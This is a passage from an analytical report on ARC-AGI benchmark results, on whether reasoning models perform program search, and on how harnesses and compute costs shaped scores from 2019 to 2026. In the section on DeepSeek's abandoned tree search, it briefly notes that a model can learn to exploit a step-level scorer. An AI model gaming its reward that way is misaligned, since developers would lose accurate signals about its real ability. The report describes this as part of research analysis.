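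The range is only a rough guide, because the three scores come from three different sets of tasks. Subtracting NVARC's private 24.03% from the pair's 31.53% would not reliably measure what AlexNot added. Combining different solvers also tends to raise scores whatever their design. A better test would add to NVARC a neural solver that also scores 13% and see whether it helps as much as AlexNot does. If it helped less, that would suggest that part of AlexNot's gain came from symbolic search in particular.

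### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), a press release for the winning team, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. She worked with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, and used open-source AI. Four of the 3,543 teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, which nobody had won before. Chen's score is presumably from the private set, which the contest uses to rank final entries.

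Eleven months earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* had argued that engineering could close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that matching human efficiency would take new scientific ideas. In 2026, four winning teams reached high accuracy within the contest's hardware limits, which suggests that they drew on something widely available, such as better open models, rather than each making a separate discovery. The press release does not describe how Chen's system works, so her score is not evidence for or against program search.

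Setting the best results side by side keeps the private and semi-private sets apart:

| Year and test | Private set, contest hardware | Semi-private set, commercial models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, ARC-AGI-1 | About 20%, search over handmade operations | No comparable result |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5%, test-time training | 53.6%, Berman's evolving Python programs |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03%, test-time training on a model that had learned from artificial puzzles | 54%, Poetiq's loop, which writes and runs code |
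| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% (presumably private), Chen's system | 72.9%, Land's ensemble, and later 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 without a special solver |

Explicit program search had a clear lead only in 2020, when neural networks could barely attempt the puzzles. By 2024, test-time training had overtaken it on contest hardware. Among solvers with no spending limit, those that wrote and ran programs still led in 2025, but a language model proposed the programs, and better models improved the results. By mid-2026, a model without any external search had beaten the best of these solvers. The scores of solvers that use external search don't show whether such a model searches within its own reasoning.

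The evidence is better for combining program search with direct prediction than for program search alone. Li and colleagues found that the two methods suit different puzzles, and AlexNot's partnership with NVARC suggests the same. But these systems solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 or a third of ARC-AGI-2. The advantage of combining methods might shrink as the neural part improves, because a model that already solves 90% of the puzzles leaves few for program search to solve.

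### Programs that model a game

In ARC-AGI-3, solvers have used programs to predict what each move in a game will do, rather than to turn one grid into another as in a grid puzzle. A solver can check its program against the moves it has already made, then plan by running the program instead of using up real moves.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that can build and test such a program, at 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986. Another entry, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule would have predicted the game's recorded history before using more moves on it. Tycho's score is not comparable with results on the hidden games because it comes from public games and Tycho's makers submitted it themselves.

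Contest entries had to use open models on limited hardware. In mid-2026 ARC Prize gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose system plays by writing and running Python. The other two prize-winning entries choose their moves directly, and one of them had its best run with all its extra components switched off. Gerer reports that Chen's team came second in the final ARC-AGI-3 ranking, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of an NVIDIA team.

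## Is chain-of-thought reasoning a search over programs?

By mid-2026, a commercial model working alone had outscored the best ARC-AGI-2 solvers that wrapped a program search around a language model. Whether this counts against Chollet's case for program search depends on what the model does as it writes its chain of thought. If it is searching for a program, then program search is happening inside the network. Chollet proposed a version of this reading in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model that scored far above its predecessors on ARC-AGI-1.

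### Chollet's account of o3

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet repeated his view that an ordinary language model stores small programs but can't combine them into a new one when a task calls for it. He thought o3 could do this by searching among chains of thought and backtracking from those that went wrong. A second model, the evaluator, would presumably judge which chains were promising, and the language model would carry out the chosen steps.

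He compared this with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, uses to choose its moves. The search starts from the current position, follows possible continuations, scores the positions they reach, and explores the high-scoring branches further. In a chain of thought, each branch would be a different next step in the reasoning.

Chollet's main evidence was the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that o3 used. At its most expensive setting, o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle, which he took as a sign that it was exploring an enormous number of paths. He made clear that he was speculating, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

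### What reinforcement learning does to a chain of thought

The rival accounts start from how developers train these models. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its simplest model, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that simple rules supplied all the rewards. One round of training works roughly like this:

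1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a piece of mathematics or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. The chains differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A rule scores each chain. A correct answer earns points, and so does the required layout.
4. Training makes the chains with above-average scores a little more likely and the others a little less likely.
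5. The model moves on to the next problem.

Suppose two of eight chains reach the right answer and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes each successful chain more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each of the others less likely with a weight of 0.25. These weights depend only on the final answers, but if chains that include a check succeed more often, training also makes checking more common.

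Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), a newsletter post about o3's predecessor, argues that all the search happens during reinforcement learning, which tries out many chains and reinforces the habits that work. The finished model then writes a single chain. The post reverses its author's earlier guess that o1 searched while answering. It also reports that Tulu 3, an open model, began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain when its developers ran this kind of training for too long.

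### What would make a chain of thought a program?

A program in the ordinary sense has three properties that a chain of thought may lack:

- Explicit steps. The operations are definite enough that someone else could carry them out and get the same result.
- Reuse. The same steps work on a new input, such as the test grid of an ARC puzzle.
- Checking by execution. A computer can run the steps on the examples and reject the program if any output differs.

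The instruction "Move red straight towards blue until they touch" gives explicit steps and works on new grids, while "Make the picture look balanced" does neither. A computer can't run either instruction as written.

Chollet and his colleagues later used "program" in a much looser sense. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, one can interpret a chain of thought as a natural-language program that turns one internal state of the model into another. By that standard, anything a model writes for itself is a program, so the description can hardly be wrong. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, which the paper treats as a longer program. But the rule behind the puzzle was the same length for both. It makes more sense to call the rule the program and to treat most of the 138,000 tokens as a record of searching for the rule or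 rechecking it.

With that distinction, there are three hypotheses about what a reasoning model does:

- External search. Software around the model produces many chains or branches, uses a judge to compare them, and develops the better ones. This is Chollet's account of o3.
- Learned search. Within a single chain, the model proposes a rule, tests it, drops it if it fails and tries another, because training has rewarded this habit.
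- Pattern reuse. The model strings together patterns of reasoning that it stored in training. It may write "wait" or "let me check", but what follows doesn't depend on whether a rule has failed.

A system could run a thousand chains in parallel and also search within each one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published three months before the o3 preview, speculated that o1 searched or backtracked while answering, but concluded that the model had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning.

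### Did o3 use external search?

Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o3 more simply. In a statement reproduced in *o3 oh my*, a roundup of reactions to the preview, he called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and attributed o3 to more of the same training. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it again credited reinforcement learning, along with about ten times more computation in both training and reasoning.

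These people knew how the system worked, and none of them mentioned a tree search. Their statements are good but not conclusive evidence against one, since a company has reasons to be vague about its methods, and a description of the model may leave out the software around it.

There was some such software in the ARC test. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 with 6 samples per puzzle in one condition and 1,024 in the other. Dividing the reported token totals by the number of samples shows where the extra computation went:

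| 100 semi-private tasks | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | About 56,000 | About 56,000 |

The high-compute run used about 170 times as many tokens because it used about 170 times as many samples. On the 400 public tasks, its samples were shorter on average, at about 23,000 tokens against 46,000 in the low-compute run. This is what one would expect if o3 wrote many separate chains and then took a vote. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) makes this argument and notes that OpenAI had already published o1 results based on a majority vote over 64 samples. Chollet's inference from the token count therefore fails, because 1,024 long chains add up to tens of millions of tokens per puzzle with or without a search.

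ARC Prize's figure of 1.3 minutes per task for the low-compute run leaves some room for doubt. If a single puzzle took that long, each chain was generated at about 700 tokens a second, much faster than commercial models of the time usually ran. Either each sample combined several streams of text, which would allow for a hidden search, or the figure averages over puzzles that ran at the same time. ARC Prize doesn't say which.

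Writing 1,024 chains could itself be called a search. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), which defines backtracking as a return to an earlier state of the reasoning, treats parallel sampling as a shallow form of it. But voting is a worse way to choose among the chains than testing their rules on the examples, because testing could discard the wrong ones. If only one chain in a hundred finds the right rule, at least one of the 1,024 will almost certainly find it, yet the vote will go to the most common wrong answer. Greenblatt's solver could test its rules because it executed its Python programs.

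In ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), Mike Knoop still classed the o3 preview as using "search + sampling", but he classed DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 as using no search. He acknowledged that outsiders had to speculate about OpenAI's systems. Later that year, in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, he described the sample count as a setting separate from the model's reasoning effort and wrote that outsiders can't be sure which other techniques each company uses.

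### What open models show

DeepSeek's researchers tried tree search and gave it up. They had the model mark separate reasoning steps with tags and guided the search with a value model, a network that estimates how promising a partial chain is. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, hoping each would improve the other. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this failed partly because the value model was hard to train, so the reasoning model could not keep improving through search.

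The researchers also dropped the idea of scoring each step of a chain, because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to judge as correct, and a model can learn to exploit the scorer.

DeepSeek's R1 models reached roughly the level of o1's lowest setting on ARC-AGI-1 without tree search, so a model doesn't need it to reason as well as the early o1 did. Their results are weaker evidence about o3, which scored far higher.

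Tree search may still help, despite DeepSeek's failure with it. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes building it into training. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests while using 5.7 times fewer hours of computing, and its developers called this the best result for a model of that size. A company could search explicitly during training and still release a model that writes a single chain, so outsiders would see only learned search.

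### Does a single chain search?

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses the term "in-context search" for repeated attempts and revisions within one chain, and notes that this behaviour emerges from reinforcement learning in R1 and similar models. With a single sample, such models reach high accuracy and outperform earlier language models that relied on many samples. That favours learned search over external search, but it doesn't show that the revisions contribute to the accuracy, because a model could write "wait, that's wrong" as a habit of style.

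A better test is to look inside the model. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal numerical states instead of words. At each step, Cui and Ye decoded the probability the model gave each answer to a multiple-choice question. The model first spread probability across the answers, then leaned towards one, and then either settled on it or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the first phase became 54% shorter. A fixed routine would not get shorter when there was less to rule out, so this is good evidence that a network can learn to search without a search procedure around it. However, the model chose among answers that the question supplied, which is far easier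 than inventing a rule.

Other evidence favours pattern reuse. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined distilled models, which learn by imitating text from larger ones. Their training text came from two models, one that reasons straight ahead and one that backtracks. Which style the distilled models used depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. Starting an answer with "Okay" instead of "Let" could change its length, structure and accuracy. The models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, but not on altered arithmetic, where it would have helped.

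This result probably applies less to models trained by reinforcement learning, since a model trained only to imitate can copy the form of a search without the rewards that make searching useful. Still, it shows that backtracking in a transcript is weak evidence that the model is searching effectively.

The released version of o3 gives ambiguous evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3's quicker answers were more often right and that its wrong answers tended to use more tokens. A program search that couldn't find a fitting rule would use more tokens, but so would a confused model.

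### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 misread the games

The ARC-AGI-3 games give a better view of reasoning, because every move tests the model's current hypothesis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of the two models, which both scored under 0.5%. Staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so the findings about it depend on explanations from a separate run, in a mode that asks for fuller ones.

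The most common failure was noticing a local effect without drawing a correct general rule from it. In a game called cd82, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another dips it in paint. But it never combined these facts into a program that rotates the container and then dips it to reproduce the target picture.

Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout. This is close to what pattern reuse predicts, which is that the model retrieves the nearest stored program and uses its moves acting on a wrong theory of the game.

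The two models failed differently, though, and pattern reuse alone doesn't easily explain the difference. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without committing to any. Opus 4.7 tended to commit too soon. In ka59, it won the first level in 37 moves using the theory that a click teleports the character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept its theory and never recovered.

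A program search has to propose candidates and reject the bad ones. GPT-5.5 proposed the right rule without identifying it as correct, while Opus 4.7 chose a rule and kept it after it failed. Both can be described as poor searches, or as pattern reuse with some variety. The transcripts don't show which description is correct, but they do show that any search that took place had a very weak test for rejecting bad candidates.

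### Astra's notation and the tools it built

GPT-6 Astra's transcripts from later in the same year look much more like programs. In its notes for a game called s5i5, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation so that it could reuse them. In another game, wa30, a line of notes recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand but does not call it a programming language.

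These notes contain explicit steps that the model reuses. In the Standard harness, only the notes carry over between moves, so Astra's later moves had to depend on them. The notes are therefore better evidence than a chain of thought, which a model may ignore after writing it.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code in an isolated sandbox. Astra built a different set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, modelled the rules, searched for moves and planned ahead. In the maze game tu93, it began with a program for finding a route, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A further program compared predictions with what the game showed.

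With the sandbox, Astra's work had all three properties of a program, and some of its tools were search algorithms in the strict sense. This fits Chollet's expectation that a capable system will write new programs for new tasks. But Astra got its near-perfect scores without a sandbox, so it didn't need executable programs to play well. The tools only show how Astra works when it can run code, and its hidden reasoning without code may work quite differently. ARC Prize also warns against comparing the sandbox results with human results, because the human players had no such tools.

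### What running the program adds

The main difference Chollet saw between o3 and the guided program search he had proposed was that o3's programs are in natural language, so a computer can't run them. Another model has to judge them, and Chollet warned that this judgement might go wrong on unfamiliar tasks. A model can also check its own rule by applying it to the examples in words.

Small errors make this kind of check unreliable. Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs of 100 cells each, and a model applying the correct rule gets each cell right 99.9% of the time. It will reproduce all three grids only 74% of the time, so the correct rule will appear to fail about one check in four, while a Python program that implements it will pass every time.

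anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, found several puzzles where o3 clearly had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size or skipped a row. Large grids are especially hard, since an answer can run to 1,800 tokens without room for a single slip. If this explains many of o3's errors, it was better at finding rules than its score suggested and worse at carrying them out.

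Code tools help with both problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the released models decide when to use tools and can write Python while working on an answer. A model with such tools can turn its verbal rule into code and run it on the examples. In effect, it becomes the solver that Greenblatt assembled by hand. Some of the gap remains because certain visual rules are hard to write as code, a program can fit every example and still be wrong, and the model may not run the test.

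The other difference was that o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by itself. This objection weakened within weeks, when R1-Zero, which used no human-labelled reasoning, scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 15.8% scored by R1, which did use it. ARC Prize concluded that human labels are unnecessary where a computer can verify answers, but still necessary for reasoning across a broad range of subjects.

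### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

The hypotheses predict different results when a researcher changes the test. Comparing them this way would need puzzles in a format that models have not seen in training. ARC grids no longer qualify, since *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering although the prompt never mentioned ARC.

| Change | External search | Learned search | Pattern reuse |
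|---|---|---|---|
| Run one chain with no software around the model | Score falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Add more wrong rules that fit the first example | More branches explored | Longer chain, with more rules tried and dropped | Length hardly changes |
| Keep the rule but change how the puzzle looks | Little change | Little change | Different strategy, lower score |
| Alter the chain so that a failed check reads as passed | Other branches can correct it | Model keeps the wrong rule | Answer hardly changes |

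The last change is the most informative because it tests whether the check affects the answer. The check has no effect if a model writes "this rule fails on the second example" and still reaches the same answer after a researcher changes "fails" to "works".

Researchers have made simpler versions of some of these changes. Cui and Ye's implausible options resemble the second row in reverse, and the finding about "Okay" and "Let" resembles the third. Anyone can test all of them on a model with published weights, but only Astra's developers could do so on Astra, because only they can read and alter its hidden reasoning.

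The results could differ between models and between tasks. A model might search when a puzzle has two plausible rules and fall back on a familiar pattern when there are twenty. The useful measurement for Chollet's thesis would be how the number of rules at which a model stops searching changes as developers add training and computation.

### Has Chollet changed his mind?

Chollet has softened his account but not withdrawn it. In October 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, he compared a language model to a database of millions of programs and described prompt engineering as a search through them. In December 2024 he credited the search to o3 rather than to the person writing the prompts. The following month he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but that it gave little indication of how much.

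By January 2026, Chollet's account of chain-of-thought reasoning no longer included tree search. *ARC Prize 2025*, which he co-wrote, lists improving a chain of thought with feedback from a verifier as one kind of refinement loop, alongside test-time training and evolving programs. It says that reasoning models do well only in subjects they already know a lot about, and that AGI will need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. Knoop had moved in the same direction in June 2025, when he placed o3 between deep learning and program synthesis but nearer to deep learning.

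Chollet's 2024 account made a falsifiable claim about mechanism, and for o3 the evidence is now mostly against it. His later wording is compatible with external search, learned search and pattern reuse, so he can treat the success of reasoning models as support for program search whichever of the three explains it. His critics can fairly ask what result he would count against the program-search view.

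## How fast did ARC scores rise, and at what cost?

Reasoning models' ARC scores have risen steeply, and each version of the test has taken less time to saturate than the one before. People can disagree about when a test is saturated, but a workable marker is 85%, the score ARC Prize requires for its grand prize. By that marker, ARC-AGI-1 took about five years to saturate, ARC-AGI-2 between 11 and 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months, though the ARC-AGI-3 figure depends on which harness one accepts.

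### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published the first test in November 2019, and language models made almost no progress on it for the next four years. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models answering without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first test in March 2026.

The jump came in December 2024 with the preview of o3, which ARC Prize ran with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024.

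| Date | System | Score | Test set | Harness | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Not stated | None | — |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private | None | — |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | Semi-private | 6 samples per task | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | Semi-private | 1,024 samples per task | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 82.8% | Public | 6 samples per task | $167 |
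| December 2024 | o3 preview | 91.5% | Public | 1,024 samples per task | $1,900 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Semi-private | None | $0.52 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | Semi-private | None | $0.67 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | Semi-private | None | — |

The larger o3 run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. On the semi-private tasks, this cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 24.3% to 12.5%, or about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks.

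The dollar figures for o3 are estimates. OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, and ARC Prize has since recalculated the costs twice, using the prices of two other OpenAI models. Most of the table now assumes $80 per million tokens, but the $167 figure comes from a run of 111 million tokens priced at about $600 per million. At that older rate, the $26 run would have cost about $200 a puzzle and the $4,560 run about $34,000. Repricing does not change the amount of computation, so the cost ratio between the two settings is more reliable than either price.

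Even at the lower price, the cost of a given score has fallen sharply. Claude Opus 4.8, at its lowest effort setting, slightly beat o3's best semi-private score for 67 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That is about 1/6,800 of what o3 cost a year and a half earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher for even less, in a run that ARC Prize verified.

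ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models tested since June 2026, shows ten models tied at 98.5%, the highest score listed. The tie suggests that all ten fail the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles are ambiguous.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Three months earlier, it had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the new puzzles even with heavy computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April differed from the preview and scored about 3%.

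The scores below are for commercial models working without a special solver, which ARC Prize tests on the semi-private tasks.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, released version | About 3% | — |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | — |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | — |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | — |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.08% | $2.74 |
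| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — |

Most of the rise took place in a few months. IntuitionLabs, which takes its figures for the two GPT-5 models from OpenAI, notes that no system on the public leaderboards exceeded 5% in early 2025. By December the best models were close to the average human participant's score of 60%, and in February Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it comfortably. That was eleven months after the benchmark's release, and the model fell less than half a point short of the 85% marker. Claude Fable 5 was clearly above the marker by the fifteenth month, so the time to saturation is given as a range of eleven to fifteen months.

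Progress then slowed as scores approached 100%. In November the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8%. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so the gap between first and third is two or three tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3

No leading model reached 1% when ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games on 25 March 2026. Differences between scores this low mean very little. The Decoder reported Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%, while the April edition of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* put Opus first with 0.50%.

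Costs in this table are for a whole run, which for the semi-private set means 55 games.

| Date | System | Score | Test set | Harness | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private | Standard | About $8,900 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Semi-private | Standard | — |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Semi-private | Standard | About $10,000 |
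| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Semi-private | Standard | — |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Semi-private | Standard | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's own | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | $18,817 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Semi-private | Not stated | — |
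| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Semi-private | Not stated | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Semi-private | Not stated | — |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored about 18 times as high as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. In July, Alberto extrapolated from that increase and predicted that scores would saturate by the end of the year, but they did so in less than two months.

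The scoring rule accounts for some of this suddenness. Because it squares the ratio of moves, a system that finishes every level scores about 11% if it takes three times as many moves as the human baseline and 100% if it matches the baseline. But the early models failed most levels outright, so the improvement in ability was large on any scale.

### How much did the harness add?

In July, OpenAI investigated why its models did badly on the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

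OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard approach as the fair way to compare companies. It describes the remaining dispute as whether the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Anthropic's already had. If it did, the July comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 was not quite even.

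ARC Prize's own tests of Astra in September confirmed that memory matters. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort under both conditions. The costs below are for a whole run, to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
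| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affected the score. With the Standard harness, Astra needed a lot of reasoning on each move to make up for what it had forgotten. It scored twice as high with no hidden reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward.

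More effort also usually made a run cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. One that doesn't can continue until it reaches the move limit of five times the human baseline. For the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both conditions, the Provider Adapter runs were 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) understates the model's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, even though the test used public games, which it found easier than the semi-private ones. In the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needed its harness to reach 99.9%, but a weaker model in the same harness would have scored far lower.

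ARC Prize originally opposed harnesses on the official leaderboard because they let a human designer supply strategies for the games. That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which supplies no strategy and uses features OpenAI provides for any long conversation. But ARC Prize had also said that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra did not solve them in it.

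The November scores are harder to interpret because the *Results* page gives one score per model without naming the harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either condition. The *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches its Provider Adapter run and not the 62.7% from the Standard harness. The other November scores, which range from 97.72% to 100%, are therefore probably Provider Adapter results too. If so, Astra's 62.7% may still be the best score in the Standard harness, and ARC-AGI-3 is saturated only for models that can keep their reasoning between moves.

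### Models that solve the grids but not the games

Outside the leading group, scores have risen much further on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. Six models on the *Results* page scored between 60% and 80% on ARC-AGI-2 but below 11% on ARC-AGI-3. The last four rows of this table show stronger models for comparison.

| Model | Company | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | DeepSeek | 78.1% | 5.81% |
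| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September version | DeepSeek | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | Inception | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 92.5% | 7.78% |

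Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score about two points apart on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and 70 points apart on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model's ARC-AGI-2 score is a poor guide to its ARC-AGI-3 score, even among models released within a few weeks of each other.

The harness may explain some of these gaps, since a model would score lower on the Standard harness than with its memory intact, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Keeping the reasoning roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Tripling the scores of the first six models would bring Grok 4.7 to about 30% and leave the rest below 18%. The comparison is also incomplete, because several strong models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, have no ARC-AGI-3 score on the page.

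### What people cost

When ARC Prize tested o3 in 2024, it noted that a person would solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle for roughly $5. The cheaper o3 setting cost about five times as much, and the more expensive one about 900 times as much. ARC Prize expected models to become competitive with human work fairly soon, and on this test they did. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 52 cents per puzzle, about a tenth of the human price.

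Models now compete with people on price on ARC-AGI-2 as well. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 72% of the puzzles at a cost of $2.74 per puzzle attempted, or about $3.80 per puzzle solved. Participants in the human study earned $5 per puzzle solved.

The games still cost much more for a machine to play than for a person. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, which is about 27 times as much.

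That ratio somewhat overstates Astra's relative cost, because people often failed to finish. If testers completed 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each game completed by a person cost about $35 including the bonus. Astra finished nearly everything, so it cost roughly ten times as much per completed game. The price of a given ARC-AGI-1 score fell by much more than a factor of ten in a year and a half.

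ARC Prize also calculated the cost of powering a tester's brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session and 0.067 cents per game, which makes Astra about half a million times as expensive.

ARC Prize considers energy a closer comparison with AI than wages, but its calculation compares OpenAI's retail price with the cost of electricity for a brain. OpenAI's price has to help pay for chips, buildings and staff, while the figure for the brain leaves out food, housing and twenty years of education. A proper comparison would use the electricity that Astra consumed, but ARC Prize gives no figure for that. The brain would probably still use far less energy, but nobody can calculate the difference from these numbers.

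The cost of testing has become an obstacle. According to a note on its page, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more.

### Fewer moves, more money

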